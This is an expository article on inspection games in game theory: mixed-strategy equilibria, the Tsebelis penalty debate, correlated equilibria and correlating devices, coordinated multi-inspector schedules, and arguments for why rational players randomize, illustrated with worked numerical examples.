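# Random inspections without a correlating device: mixed strategies and common priors in inspection games

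## What is an inspection game, and why does its solution involve chance?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of one party checking whether another is keeping to a rule. Each check uses some of the inspector's resources. The inspected party would gain by breaking the rule unnoticed but would be worse off if caught. Examples include a ticket inspector and a tram passenger, a tax office and a taxpayer, and an international agency and a state that has signed an arms treaty. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has an unusual solution for such cases. Each side leaves its choice to chance, so the inspector checks with a certain probability and the inspected party breaks the rule with a certain probability.

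The first serious attempts to work this out date from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of treaty inspections (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). Melvin Dresher's early model gave the inspector a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and in 1966 Michael Maschler added an inspector who commits to a strategy in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2016) builds on both and still uses the theft of nuclear material as a leading example. Inspection games are now also applied well beyond disarmament. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a handbook survey, covers auditing, accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, and *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano, 2016) applies the basic game to tax evasion.

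Arms control officials have often disliked these models' premise that a state might cheat on a treaty it has just ratified. Avenhaus rightly answers that to show a state will comply under a given inspection scheme, the analyst must work out what it would get by not complying, and so must include the violation in the model even when the hope is that it never happens.

### Two players with two actions each

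In the simplest version, the inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the inspected party chooses whether to comply or violate, each without seeing the other's choice. An inspection always finds any violation.

Each outcome gives each side a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that side. Compliance is worth 0 to the inspected party. A violation that goes undetected is worth *b*, and a detected one costs a penalty *f*, so its payoff is −*f*. The inspector pays *c* for an inspection and loses *d* if a violation goes undetected. All four numbers are positive, and *c* is smaller than *d*. In the running example *b* = 2, *f* = 8, *c* = 1 and *d* = 10. The inspector's payoff stands first in each cell:

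| | Comply | Violate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inspect** | −*c*, 0 (here −1, 0) | −*c*, −*f* (here −1, −8) |
| **Do not inspect** | 0, 0 (here 0, 0) | −*d*, *b* (here −10, 2) |

If the inspected party is sure that an inspection is coming, it complies, since 0 is better than −8. But an inspector who is sure of compliance will stay at home to avoid losing 1. If the inspected party is sure that nobody will come, it violates and collects 2. An inspector who is sure of a violation will then inspect, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. This leads back to the first step, and the cycle can repeat forever.

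A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium, because in each cell one player would do better by switching.

The circle exists only for some payoffs. If an inspection were worse for the inspector than an undetected violation, the inspector would never inspect and the inspected party would always violate. That party would also always violate if getting caught still left it better off than complying. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, makes this point about economic sanctions that cost the target country less than it gains by its offence. The circle also disappears if inspecting has no drawback. In one of the arms control models that Avenhaus describes, inspections cost nothing, so the agency saves nothing by staying away, and in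 equilibrium the state complies for certain as long as the chance of detection is high enough. Once he adds false alarms, which hurt both sides, certain compliance is no longer an equilibrium.

### The indifference calculation

The basic game has an equilibrium only if the players can use mixed strategies as well as pure ones. A pure strategy names one action, while a mixed strategy selects among actions with fixed probabilities. Rasmusen (2005) writes in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* that a mixed strategy tells the player "what dice to throw in order to choose an action".

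A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, because otherwise the player would always choose the better one. Each side's probabilities must therefore make the *other* side indifferent between its two actions, and this condition is used to find them.

Let *p* be the probability of inspection. By violating, the inspected party gains *b* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *f* with probability *p*, so it expects (1 − *p*)*b* − *pf*. By complying it gets 0. The two are equal when

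*p*\* = *b* / (*b* + *f*).

Let *q* be the probability of a violation. An inspector who inspects pays *c* whatever happens. One who does not inspect expects to lose *qd*. The two are equal when

*q*\* = *c* / *d*.

In the running example, *p*\* = 2/10 = 0.2 and *q*\* = 1/10 = 0.1, so the inspector checks one time in five and the inspected party violates one time in ten. This is the only equilibrium of the game. If the inspector checked a quarter of the time, a violation would bring 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 8 = −0.5 on average, so the inspected party would always comply. The inspector would then want to stop checking. If the inspector checked only 15% of the time, a violation would bring +0.5 on average, and the inspected party would always violate.

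Suppose that over 1,000 occasions the inspector visits on 200 and the inspected party violates on 100. If the violation rate is the same whether or not the inspector visits, the inspector catches 20 violations and misses 80. The inspector loses 200 on the visits and 800 on the missed violations, for an average payoff of −1 per occasion. The inspected party gains 160 from the 80 missed violations and loses 160 on the 20 that are caught, so its average payoff is 0, the same as if it had never violated.

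*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. The equilibrium of the basic game falls short of that ideal because it only limits violations to a level at which inspecting is barely worthwhile.

According to a newspaper story, Munich's city treasurer complained in July 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus modelled the problem as a game between the transport authority and a passenger, with a fare, a fine, and a cost for each check. In equilibrium, the authority checks with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. The fines then exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. The actual rate of checks in Munich was close to the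 formula, yet the fines did not cover the costs. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not purely random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them. He also thinks that the inspectors took too little account of when, how often and how long different passengers travel. Both explanations are guesses, though reasonable ones. The formula assumes that passengers cannot predict when they will be checked, and a given inspection rate deters them only if that is true.

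To compute their own part of the equilibrium, each player must also know the other's payoffs. The inspector's probability *p*\* contains only the inspected party's payoffs, *b* and *f*, while the violation probability *q*\* contains only the inspector's payoffs, *c* and *d*. Game theorists call a fact mutual knowledge if every player knows it, and common knowledge if every player also knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose a factory has seen a leaked budget and knows what an inspection costs the environmental agency, but the agency has not heard of the leak. Then the cost is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, and the agency may badly misjudge what the factory will do.

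### What a higher fine does

Suppose a legislator finds a violation rate of 10 per cent too high and raises the penalty *f* from 8 to 18. The inspection probability halves to 2/20 = 0.1, but the violation probability is still 1/10. Out of a thousand occasions, the inspector now visits 100. The inspected party still violates on 100, and the inspector catches 10 of these violations and misses 90. The inspector makes a hundred fewer visits than before but misses ten more violations, so the total loss is still 100 + 900 = 1,000.

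Raising the fine does not change the equilibrium violation rate, because that rate has to keep the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and the fine is not part of the inspector's payoffs. Tsebelis, who made the result famous with a game between police and speeding drivers, also describes it as a series of adjustments over time. When the penalty goes up, drivers at first speed less. The police notice that there are fewer speeders to catch and patrol less. Drivers notice this and speed more, until speeding returns to its old rate with fewer patrols than before.

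Rewarding good behaviour doesn't reduce violations either. If the payoff for compliance were 1 instead of 0 in the running example, with the fine back at 8, the inspection rate would again fall to 0.1 and the violation rate would again stay at 0.1. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, lowers the violation rate from 0.1 to 0.05, because the inspector is now willing to keep checking a party that violates less often. Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs.

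The Munich game is an exception because the fine goes to the transport authority, so it appears in the inspector's payoffs as well as the passenger's. Doubling the fine halves both the rate of checks and the rate of fare dodging. Whether a higher fine deters violations in equilibrium therefore depends partly on who gets the money.

### The dispute over Tsebelis's result

The result annoyed people because it seemed to undercut a school of policy advice. According to the summary in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002), the economist Gary Becker suggested in 1968 that the best enforcement combines the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible probabilities of catching offenders. Tsebelis argued that this approach commits what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella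 can treat the probability of rain as fixed, since rain does not respond to umbrellas. Police patrols do respond to speeding, so a driver or legislator who treats the probability of meeting a patrol as fixed will predict the wrong thing.

Tsebelis had little evidence from real crime. He cited as indirect support a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, in which Daniel Nagin found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. But studies could also fail to confirm a real effect that is hard to measure, so the review is weak evidence either way.

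The first replies appeared in an exchange titled *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990). William Bianco argued that a one-shot game is the wrong model because the police and the public meet repeatedly, and in a repeated game a player can base today's conduct on what the other side did yesterday. Peter Ordeshook wanted a model with more than two players and accused Tsebelis of technical errors. The 1989 article does overstate at least one claim, a theorem that a two-player game with no equilibrium in pure strategies has exactly one in mixed strategies. If the inspector in the running example had two equally good teams to send, any division of the 20 per cent between them would be an equilibrium, so there would be infinitely many. The error does not affect the two-by-two game.

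Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, were less critical. They found that the result holds in some games and fails in others, depending on how a player is linked to the rest, and they gave general conditions for each case. Some accounts list Manfred Holler alongside Tsebelis in this debate. Franckx credits Holler with a similar result, so he was closer to an ally than a critic.

The most damaging reply came from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, who named the result the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and argued that it has narrow scope. They argued that it fails if the policy-maker moves first, and that if both sides move at once, it holds only when the choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small. They compared the offender to a shopper who can buy only fifty apples or none. A drop in the price may leave this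 shopper still buying none, even though the same shopper would have bought two or three if the shop sold them singly. Tsebelis (1993), *Penalty and Crime*, responded with two further models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one with many strategies. In both, penalties changed the behaviour of the police but not the level of crime.

Franckx later worked out how much of this disagreement was real. In his model a firm can choose among several levels of spending on compliance, and the fine depends on how far it falls short. He found that the fines determine which levels the firm chooses between at random, while the probability of each level depends only on what the agency gains and loses by inspecting.

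Suppose, for example, that a full filter costs a factory 10, half a filter costs 5, and the fine is 6 for half a filter and 11 for none. In equilibrium the factory sometimes fits the full filter and sometimes fits nothing. Raising the top fine from 11 to just under 12 changes only the inspection rate. Above 12, fitting nothing becomes too risky, and the factory sometimes fits the full filter and sometimes half of one. A large enough rise therefore changes behaviour, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen said it would. The new violations are milder, but they may be more frequent. Suppose an inspection costs the agency 1, and the agency gains 10 from catching a factory with no filter and 4 from catching one with half a filter. The violation rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.25 when the top fine passes 12.

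In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) let the inspector commit to a strategy first, as Maschler had, and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law then increase the number of violations. This result counts against Tsebelis's recommendation to reduce violations by changing the monitoring agency's payoffs.

In the two-by-two game, with simultaneous choices and a fine that the inspector does not collect, the result follows from arithmetic, and none of these replies refutes it. The dispute is over how often real enforcement resembles that game. The result also concerns equilibrium, and Tsebelis himself accepts that a higher penalty will reduce violations in the short run. If an agency takes years to cut its inspections, the short run may be what matters to a legislator. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, is among those who have since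 studied the question in the laboratory.

### What the example leaves open

The calculation gave the inspector and the inspected party each their own probability. Neither side based its choice on a traffic light or public lottery, and the count of 20 violations caught and 80 missed relied on their choices being independent. Yet the two probabilities fit each other exactly, which raises the question of whether random inspection needs a correlating device, that is, a source of related signals on which the players base their actions.

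Another difficulty is that at *p*\* = 0.2 the inspected party does equally well by complying, violating, or mixing the two, so it has no positive reason to violate exactly one time in ten. The inspector could likewise get the same −1 by inspecting every time. Rasmusen calls this the more troubling objection to mixed strategies, because the equilibrium collapses if an indifferent player drifts even slightly from the prescribed probability and the other side responds. He is less worried by the objection that people do not act at random, and points out that the US tax authority does pick some returns for audit by chance. But this practice does not explain why a rational player would keep to one particular probability when others would give the same expected payoff.

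The inspected party is indifferent only if it thinks the chance of inspection is 0.2, and the inspector only if it thinks the chance of a violation is 0.1. Each can calculate these figures from the payoffs, but each must also expect the other to act on the calculation. How much do the two sides have to know, or believe in common, before those expectations are justified?

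## Does random inspection need a correlating device?

A traffic light is a correlating device, since a driver who sees green can count on the cross traffic seeing red. Robert Aumann brought such devices into game theory in 1974 and compared them with ordinary mixed strategies in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). In both cases, each player observes a random event and acts on it. These events are independent when players use mixed strategies, but with a device, one player's event can carry information about the other's.

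Correlated equilibrium can be defined using a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution that all the players know, and privately recommends to each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, given their own recommendation, gains by disobeying it while the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, because the mediator may draw the recommendations independently. There need not be an actual mediator. Aumann's main theorem of 1987 derives the same distributions from rational players with a common prior. In his 1974 model, the players act on outside events that each of them partly observes. Forges and Ray (2024) review that model in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, which has the same title as Aumann's original article.

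### A game in which a device pays

Aumann's example is chicken, a game between two drivers heading straight at each other. Each can swerve or drive on, with these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Drive on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Drive on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other drives on and gets 7. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. They crash with probability 1/9, and each gets 4⅔ on average.

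Suppose a device picks one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, and so gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, and so gets 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average.

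No lottery over the Nash equilibria can match this, because the two payoffs add up to 10 here and to at most 9⅓ in any Nash equilibrium. A public coin toss to decide who swerves would give each driver only 4.5. The device does better because a driver who swerves doesn't know whether the other is swerving too.

### Four conditions for obedience

The inspection game also has an outcome like a crash. When an inspection coincides with a violation, the inspector gets −1 and the inspected party gets −8, the lowest combined payoff in the table. A device that prevented inspections and violations from coinciding might seem to help.

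Let *w* be the probability that the device recommends an inspection and compliance, *x* no inspection and compliance, *y* an inspection and a violation, and *z* no inspection and a violation. An inspector who receives "inspect" pays *c* by obeying. By staying at home instead, the inspector would lose *d* whenever the other side has received "violate", which is the case in *y* out of *w* + *y*. Obeying is at least as good if *dy* ≥ *c*(*w* + *y*). The other three recommendations give similar conditions:

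| Recommendation | Condition for obeying it | In the running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Inspect" | *dy* ≥ *c*(*w* + *y*) | 9*y* ≥ *w* |
| "Do not inspect" | *c*(*x* + *z*) ≥ *dz* | *x* ≥ 9*z* |
| "Comply" | *fw* ≥ *bx* | 4*w* ≥ *x* |
| "Violate" | *bz* ≥ *fy* | *z* ≥ 4*y* |

In the running example the four conditions link up into a chain:

*x* ≥ 9*z* ≥ 36*y* ≥ 4*w* ≥ *x*.

The chain starts and ends with *x*, so no step in it can be a strict inequality. All five terms are equal, which makes *w* a quarter of *x*, *z* a ninth and *y* a thirty-sixth. As the four probabilities must add up to 1, there is only one solution:

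| | Comply | Violate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inspect** | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| **Do not inspect** | 0.72 | 0.08 |

These are the products of the two Nash probabilities: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and so on. An inspection is as likely when the inspected party complies (0.18 out of 0.90) as when it violates (0.02 out of 0.10), so neither side's recommendation contains any information about the other's. The same chain works for any *b*, *f*, *c* and *d* that fit the basic game, since its factors always multiply to 1. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore the independent Nash mixture. A correlating device is neither necessary nor useful between an inspector and an inspected party, since each can randomize on its own.

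Any link between the two choices favours one side, and the other side does better by ignoring the device. For example, the overall rates could stay at 0.2 and 0.1 while inspections coincide with violations more often, so that *y* is 0.04 and *z* is 0.06. An inspected party told to violate would then face a 40 per cent chance of inspection and lose 2 on average by violating, so it would comply. If the device instead kept inspections and violations apart altogether, as the comparison with a crash suggested, an inspector told to inspect would know that the other side was complying, and would not inspect.

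### The general results behind the example

Calvó-Armengol's *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games* sorts the two-by-two games in which neither player has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other does) into two classes. Competitive games, such as the inspection game, have a single correlated equilibrium, while coordination games and anticoordination games such as chicken have many.

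In a footnote, Aumann covers another family, two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a combination of pairs of optimal strategies, so a device cannot improve on those. The inspection game isn't zero-sum as it stands, but two bonuses make it so. The inspector gets an extra 8 whenever the inspected party violates, and the inspected party gets an extra 1 whenever the inspector visits. Neither side can influence its own bonus, so neither has any reason to choose differently. The payoffs, with the inspector's first, now cancel in every cell: −1 and 1 for an inspection that meets compliance, 7 and −7 for one that meets a violation, 0 and 0 when there is neither an inspection nor a violation, and −2 and 2 for a missed violation. (With other numbers, one side's payoffs may need rescaling first.) Forges and Ray report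 that Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial identified this wider class of "strategically zero-sum" games in 1978 and showed that correlation cannot improve on the Nash payoffs in any of them.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) show in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* that requiring the two sides to commit to following the device before hearing its recommendations would not help. When each player has only two actions, anyone who would gain by disobeying one recommendation can gain as much by refusing to commit and always taking the other action. This is special to small games. In rock-paper-scissors, which also has a single correlated equilibrium, players who commit in advance can sustain many other outcomes.

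Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also consider a much stronger intermediary, who can turn the other players against anyone who opts out. In the running example, such an intermediary could sustain an outcome with no inspections and no violations. Both sides would then get 0, which raises the inspector's payoff by 1 per occasion. But the intermediary would need a power to punish, which the inspector was meant to provide.

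### When the other side gets a signal

An inspector needs randomness that is both secret and objective, as Aumann's 1974 model defines those terms. An event is secret to a player if that player observes it and it is independent of everything the other players know, even if they pool their information. It is objective if all the players give it the same probability. Forges and Ray report Aumann's result that choices based on events with both properties yield exactly the payoffs of the mixed Nash equilibria. A die that the inspector rolls in private has both properties, and so does a publicly verifiable lottery whose result stays hidden until the visit.

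Without secrecy, the inspector does much worse. At an inspection probability of exactly 0.2 the inspected party is indifferent between complying and violating, so even a weak hint is enough to tip its choice. Suppose the inspector still visits a factory on one day in five, but the manager has noticed that visits are a little more likely when a certain car is parked outside the local hotel. The chance of a visit is 0.25 when the car is there, which is half of all days, and 0.15 otherwise. The factory now complies only when the car is there. Its violation rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the inspector's average loss rises from 1 to 4.45, almost all of it from missed violations. Munich's habitual fare dodgers had a signal of this kind, because they recognised the ticket inspectors in time.

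If the manager learns of every visit in advance, the factory violates on all the other days and the inspector's loss rises to 8.2. An inspector who knows about the leak does best by visiting every day. This ends the violations and brings the average loss back to 1, but it takes five times as many visits.

### Two inspectors and three sites

The answer changes when an agency has more than one inspector, as many do. Suppose two inspectors each visit one of three sites per day. A violator picks one site, knowing the inspectors' probabilities but not where they will go that day. A site's coverage is the chance that at least one inspector visits it. The violator will choose the site with the lowest coverage, so the inspectors want to make the lowest coverage as high as possible.

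| How the inspectors choose | Lowest coverage | Chance that both pick the same site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, each site with probability 1/3 | 0.556 (5/9) | 0.333 |
| Independently, with (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Independently, with (0.618, 0.382, 0) and (0, 0.382, 0.618) | 0.618 | 0.146 |
| From a secret shared schedule | 0.667 (2/3) | 0 |

The shared schedule leaves out one site at random each day and sends the inspectors to the other two. It does better because the inspectors never waste a visit by going to the same site. The three sites' coverages always add up to 2 minus the chance that the inspectors go to the same site, so the lowest coverage can reach 2/3 only if that chance is zero.

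Two inspectors who choose independently cannot achieve this. To never meet, they must have separate territories, and with three sites, one of those territories is a single site. The other inspector must divide one visit between the remaining two sites, so at least one of those sites gets a coverage of 1/2 or less. The third row of the table shows the best that independent inspectors can do.

The difference in coverage between the best independent pair (0.618) and the schedule (0.667) can determine whether anyone violates. If an undetected violation is worth 5 and the penalty is 3, coverage of at least 5/8, or 0.625, is enough to deter violations. A violator expects to gain about 0.06 against the independent pair and lose about 0.33 against the schedule.

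A shared schedule can be stolen, whereas independent draws produce no such document. A violator who sees the whole schedule goes to the empty site every time. A partial leak is less serious. If the violator learns where one inspector is going, each of the other two sites still has a 1/2 chance of being inspected under the schedule, compared with 1/3 under uniform independent draws.

Correlation of the wrong kind can also arise without a device. Aumann remarks that a player who does not know what a business school teaches may reasonably expect two others who went there to act alike. Two inspectors who trained together may likewise tend to pick the same site. If they always did, the lowest coverage could not exceed 1/3, the same limit as with one inspector.

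### What a team loses without a device

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied a team whose members all receive the same payoff and face a single adversary with opposite interests. The members can agree on their probabilities beforehand, but each must then draw independently. A team-maxmin profile is the set of independent mixed strategies with the highest guaranteed payoff, whatever the adversary does. They proved that such a profile always exists, that it always forms part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives the team more. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, restates their definitions. In the three-site example, the pair that reaches 0.618 is a team-maxmin profile.

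Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, measured how much a team loses without a correlating device by dividing its guaranteed payoff with correlated strategies by its guaranteed payoff without them. They call this ratio the Price of Uncorrelation. With the three sites, it is only about 1.08. They also proved that with two team members and an adversary who have *m* actions each, the ratio can reach *m* but not exceed it, and that each additional team member multiplies this limit by *m*.

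The example reaches the limit if an inspection counts only when both inspectors are present, perhaps because the rules require two signatures. A shared schedule can send them together to a random site, so each site has a valid inspection with probability 1/3. If they draw independently, the best they can guarantee is 1/9, so the device triples their coverage. They can do even worse if they fail to plan. Suppose one inspector always goes to the first site, the other always goes to the second, and the violator uses the third. The violator is never caught, but this is a Nash equilibrium because neither inspector can gain by moving alone.

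A shared schedule is also often easier to compute. Basilico and colleagues note that linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds the best correlated strategy, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Finding the best independent strategies is hard even for teams of fixed size, and the exact probabilities may be irrational, as they are here (0.618 is (√5 − 1)/2, rounded).

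The minmax theorem can also fail for independent teams. *Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, counts this among their main shortcomings. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, neither side loses anything by revealing its probabilities first. But independent inspectors can guarantee coverage of only 0.618, while the violator cannot hold them below 2/3 with any fixed set of probabilities, because inspectors who knew those probabilities would go to the two likeliest sites. With a shared schedule, the two figures are the same.

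Real agencies face this problem. *Defender (Mis)Coordination in Security Games*, by Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the port of Boston as a case where several defenders do not perfectly synchronise their random patrols. The paper's theoretical bounds allow extremely high losses in the worst case, but the losses in its simulations were smaller.

All this assumes that the inspectors share a goal. They then have no reason to disobey a schedule, so the obedience conditions hold automatically. Gan, Elkind and colleagues, in *Defense coordination in security games*, consider security agencies of different countries that patrol the same border, and domestic agencies with overlapping jurisdictions. Each may care more about its own sites. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) points out that the standard team concepts do not work when members have different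 payoffs. Such agencies are more like the drivers in chicken, so a schedule for them has to satisfy the obedience conditions.

### Social norms as the device

Inspectors and factories seldom have a mediator, but they operate in a society with norms. In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis argues that a social norm is better explained as a correlating device than as a Nash equilibrium. He considers a Nash equilibrium's knowledge requirements stringent and usually implausible. In his view, a correlated equilibrium requires common priors, which a shared culture can supply. If the device has perfect information, the only further assumption is that people obey the norm when doing so leaves them no worse off.

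Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, explains the metaphor in Gintis's title by comparing the norm to a choreographer who observes a random event and then directs each player. In Hédoin's example, a hawk-dove game (which has the same structure as chicken), correlated play raises each player's average payoff from 2.5 to 3⅓.

The idea is much less useful between an inspector and an inspected party. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, observes that theories of this type treat norms as a way to select one of several equilibria, but the inspection game has only one. A norm of universal compliance would not last among players with these payoffs, because the inspector would stop checking.

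A norm could still matter by changing the payoffs, for instance if violators feel guilty whether or not anyone finds out. But mild guilt works like a higher fine and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Guilt prevents violations only if it outweighs the whole gain of 2, which would remove the inspection problem altogether.

Inspectors gain from coordinating, which might seem to make them a better case for Gintis, but violators can usually learn a norm too. If custom assigns one inspector to the first site and the other to the remaining two, they never visit the same site. However, the lowest coverage of any site is then 1/2, which is worse than if each inspector had rolled a die to choose among all three. A norm of following the secret schedule would serve them better.

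Gintis's assumption about players who lose nothing by obeying does have a use in the basic game. Both sides are indifferent at the equilibrium probabilities, so the assumption covers any recommendation they receive. A professional norm of following the die would keep inspectors at one visit in five, even though their payoffs give them no reason to stick to that figure. It is much harder to imagine a norm that has factories break the rule exactly one time in ten.

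## Why would a rational player follow a mixed strategy?

A professional norm may explain why inspectors follow the die, but it gives a rational inspector no reason to follow it. The economist Robert Sugden (1991) argued in *Rational Choice* that no belief about the other side could provide such a reason. His survey treats game theory as advice on how rational people ought to choose, not as a prediction of how they behave, so a mixed strategy needs a justification that the player could act on.

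### The objection

Sugden considers two players who meet only once, so neither can learn from earlier rounds. They cannot talk, and he assumes they have no way to correlate their choices. The payoffs are common knowledge. It is also common knowledge that both players maximise their expected payoff and know every theorem about the game.

Under these conditions each player can reproduce any proof that the other can find. If there were a proof that player A must choose one strategy and player B another, B would know it, predict A's choice and pick a best reply. A would do the same. The two strategies would then be best replies to each other, so if a game has a unique rational solution, that solution is a Nash equilibrium.

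The reverse does not follow, because a game with only one Nash equilibrium may have no unique rational solution at all. Anyone who treats the equilibrium as the solution is assuming that there is one. Sugden doubts this assumption because of games like his variant of Matching Pennies, in which each player lays down a coin, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they differ. A's payoff stands first:

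| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A plays heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **A plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both coins show heads, B would rather have played tails. A would then want tails too, B would go back to heads, and A would follow. The inspection game has the same cycle of best replies, where heads stands for a visit by the inspector and a violation by the inspected party.

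If B plays heads with probability *h*, A expects 2*h* from heads and 1 − *h* from tails. These are equal when *h* = 1/3. The same calculation for B gives 1/3 as A's probability of heads. In the only Nash equilibrium, then, each player plays heads with probability 1/3, for example by rolling a die and playing heads on a one or a two.

This would be the unique rational solution only if some belief made rolling the die better for A than anything else, and no belief does. If A thinks that *h* is above 1/3, heads is best, and if below, tails is best. At exactly 1/3, A expects 2/3 whatever A does. The payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its actions, so it can never exceed the best of them.

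An inspector with instructions to visit with probability 0.2 is in the same position. In the running example, a visit costs 1 and a missed violation costs 10:

| Inspector's estimate of the chance of a violation | Visit | Stay at home | Visit with probability 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.84 |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.12 | −1 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

The mixture is never the single best choice. At an estimate of 0.10, it does only as well as visiting every day or never visiting. The philosopher Kevin Zollman likewise concludes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (2020) that even a player who knows the others are playing their part of the equilibrium has no affirmative reason to do the same.

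### Playing safe

One answer is that mixing protects a player from an opponent who can outthink them. A security strategy, or maximin strategy, maximizes the expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are security strategies. In ordinary Matching Pennies, where the loser pays the winner 1, a player who tosses a fair coin expects to break even against anyone who can't see how it lands. A player who instead reasons their way to heads may lose to an opponent who has followed the same reasoning.

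Zollman gives the example of Annie Duke, a professional poker player who found that whenever she changed her play, her opponent Erik Seidel adapted faster. She switched to a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and beat him. Zollman adds that standard decision theory does not value safety for its own sake, so the argument for playing safe needs a further principle. The argument also does not hold in general outside zero-sum games.

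The inspection game shows how badly it can fail. An inspector who visits with probability 0.2 guarantees only −8.2, because the factory might violate every time. Visiting every day guarantees −1. The factory can guarantee 0 by always complying, while any chance of a violation exposes it to a loss. Two cautious players would therefore always inspect and always comply. They would get −1 and 0, which are exactly their equilibrium payoffs, but without the risk. Aumann concedes that some games have a single Nash equilibrium that still looks unattractive, and this one seems to qualify. (Caution is no equilibrium either, since an inspector who is sure of compliance will stay at home.)

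In Sugden's game, the safety argument supports the equilibrium for only one player. A's security strategy is to play heads with probability 1/3, but B's is to play heads with probability 2/3.

The argument is stronger in the zero-sum version of the inspection game, where the two bonuses make catching a violation worth 7 to the inspector. Visiting with probability 0.2 then yields −0.2 on average whatever the factory does, and no other probability guarantees as much. The safest inspection rate therefore drops from 1 to 0.2, while the equilibrium stays the same. The argument works for an inspector who profits from catching people, such as Munich's transport authority, which keeps both fares and fines and whose safest rate of checks equals its equilibrium rate. It doesn't give an environmental agency that only wants clean rivers a reason to mix.

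Vague beliefs do not give that agency a reason to randomize either. Zollman shows that someone who can only put a probability within a range, and who judges each option by its worst expected payoff in that range, may strictly prefer to toss a coin. But if the inspector thinks the chance of a violation is between 0.05 and 0.15, the worst expected payoff is −1 for a visit, −1.5 for staying at home and −1.4 for the mixture, so the inspector visits every day.

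### A private reason each morning

A player can be unpredictable without randomizing. Zollman describes a simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each card is a number between 0 and 1, and the higher card wins. The responder's card is face up and the bettor's is hidden. If the face-up card is 0.5, the bettor should bluff with half of all losing cards. The bettor could toss a coin for each losing card, or just as well bluff with every card below 0.25 and no other losing card. The responder cannot tell which method the bettor is using. The bettor is still indifferent about which losing cards to bluff with, though, because they are all equally worthless.

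John Harsanyi went further in 1973 with an argument that game theorists call purification. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and that only that player knows by how much. Each player then almost always has one strictly best action, but still seems to everyone else to act at random.

In the running example, suppose the cost of a visit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on traffic, staffing and the inspector's other work. The inspector learns the day's cost each morning, and the factory knows only the range. If the chance of a violation is 0.094, the average loss from staying at home is 0.94. A visit is therefore the better choice whenever the day's cost is below 0.94, so the inspector visits on 20 per cent of mornings.

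This deals with only one side, since a factory facing a 20 per cent chance of a visit is still indifferent. Its gain from an undetected violation must vary privately too, say between 1.9 and 2.1. Both sides then follow cut-offs, and the equilibrium shifts a little:

| Private variation in cost and gain | Inspector visits if the cost is below | Chance of a visit | Factory violates if the gain is above | Chance of a violation |
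| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ± 0.5 | 0.733 | 0.233 | 2.427 | 0.073 |
| ± 0.1 | 0.941 | 0.206 | 2.081 | 0.094 |
| ± 0.01 | 0.994 | 0.201 | 2.008 | 0.099 |

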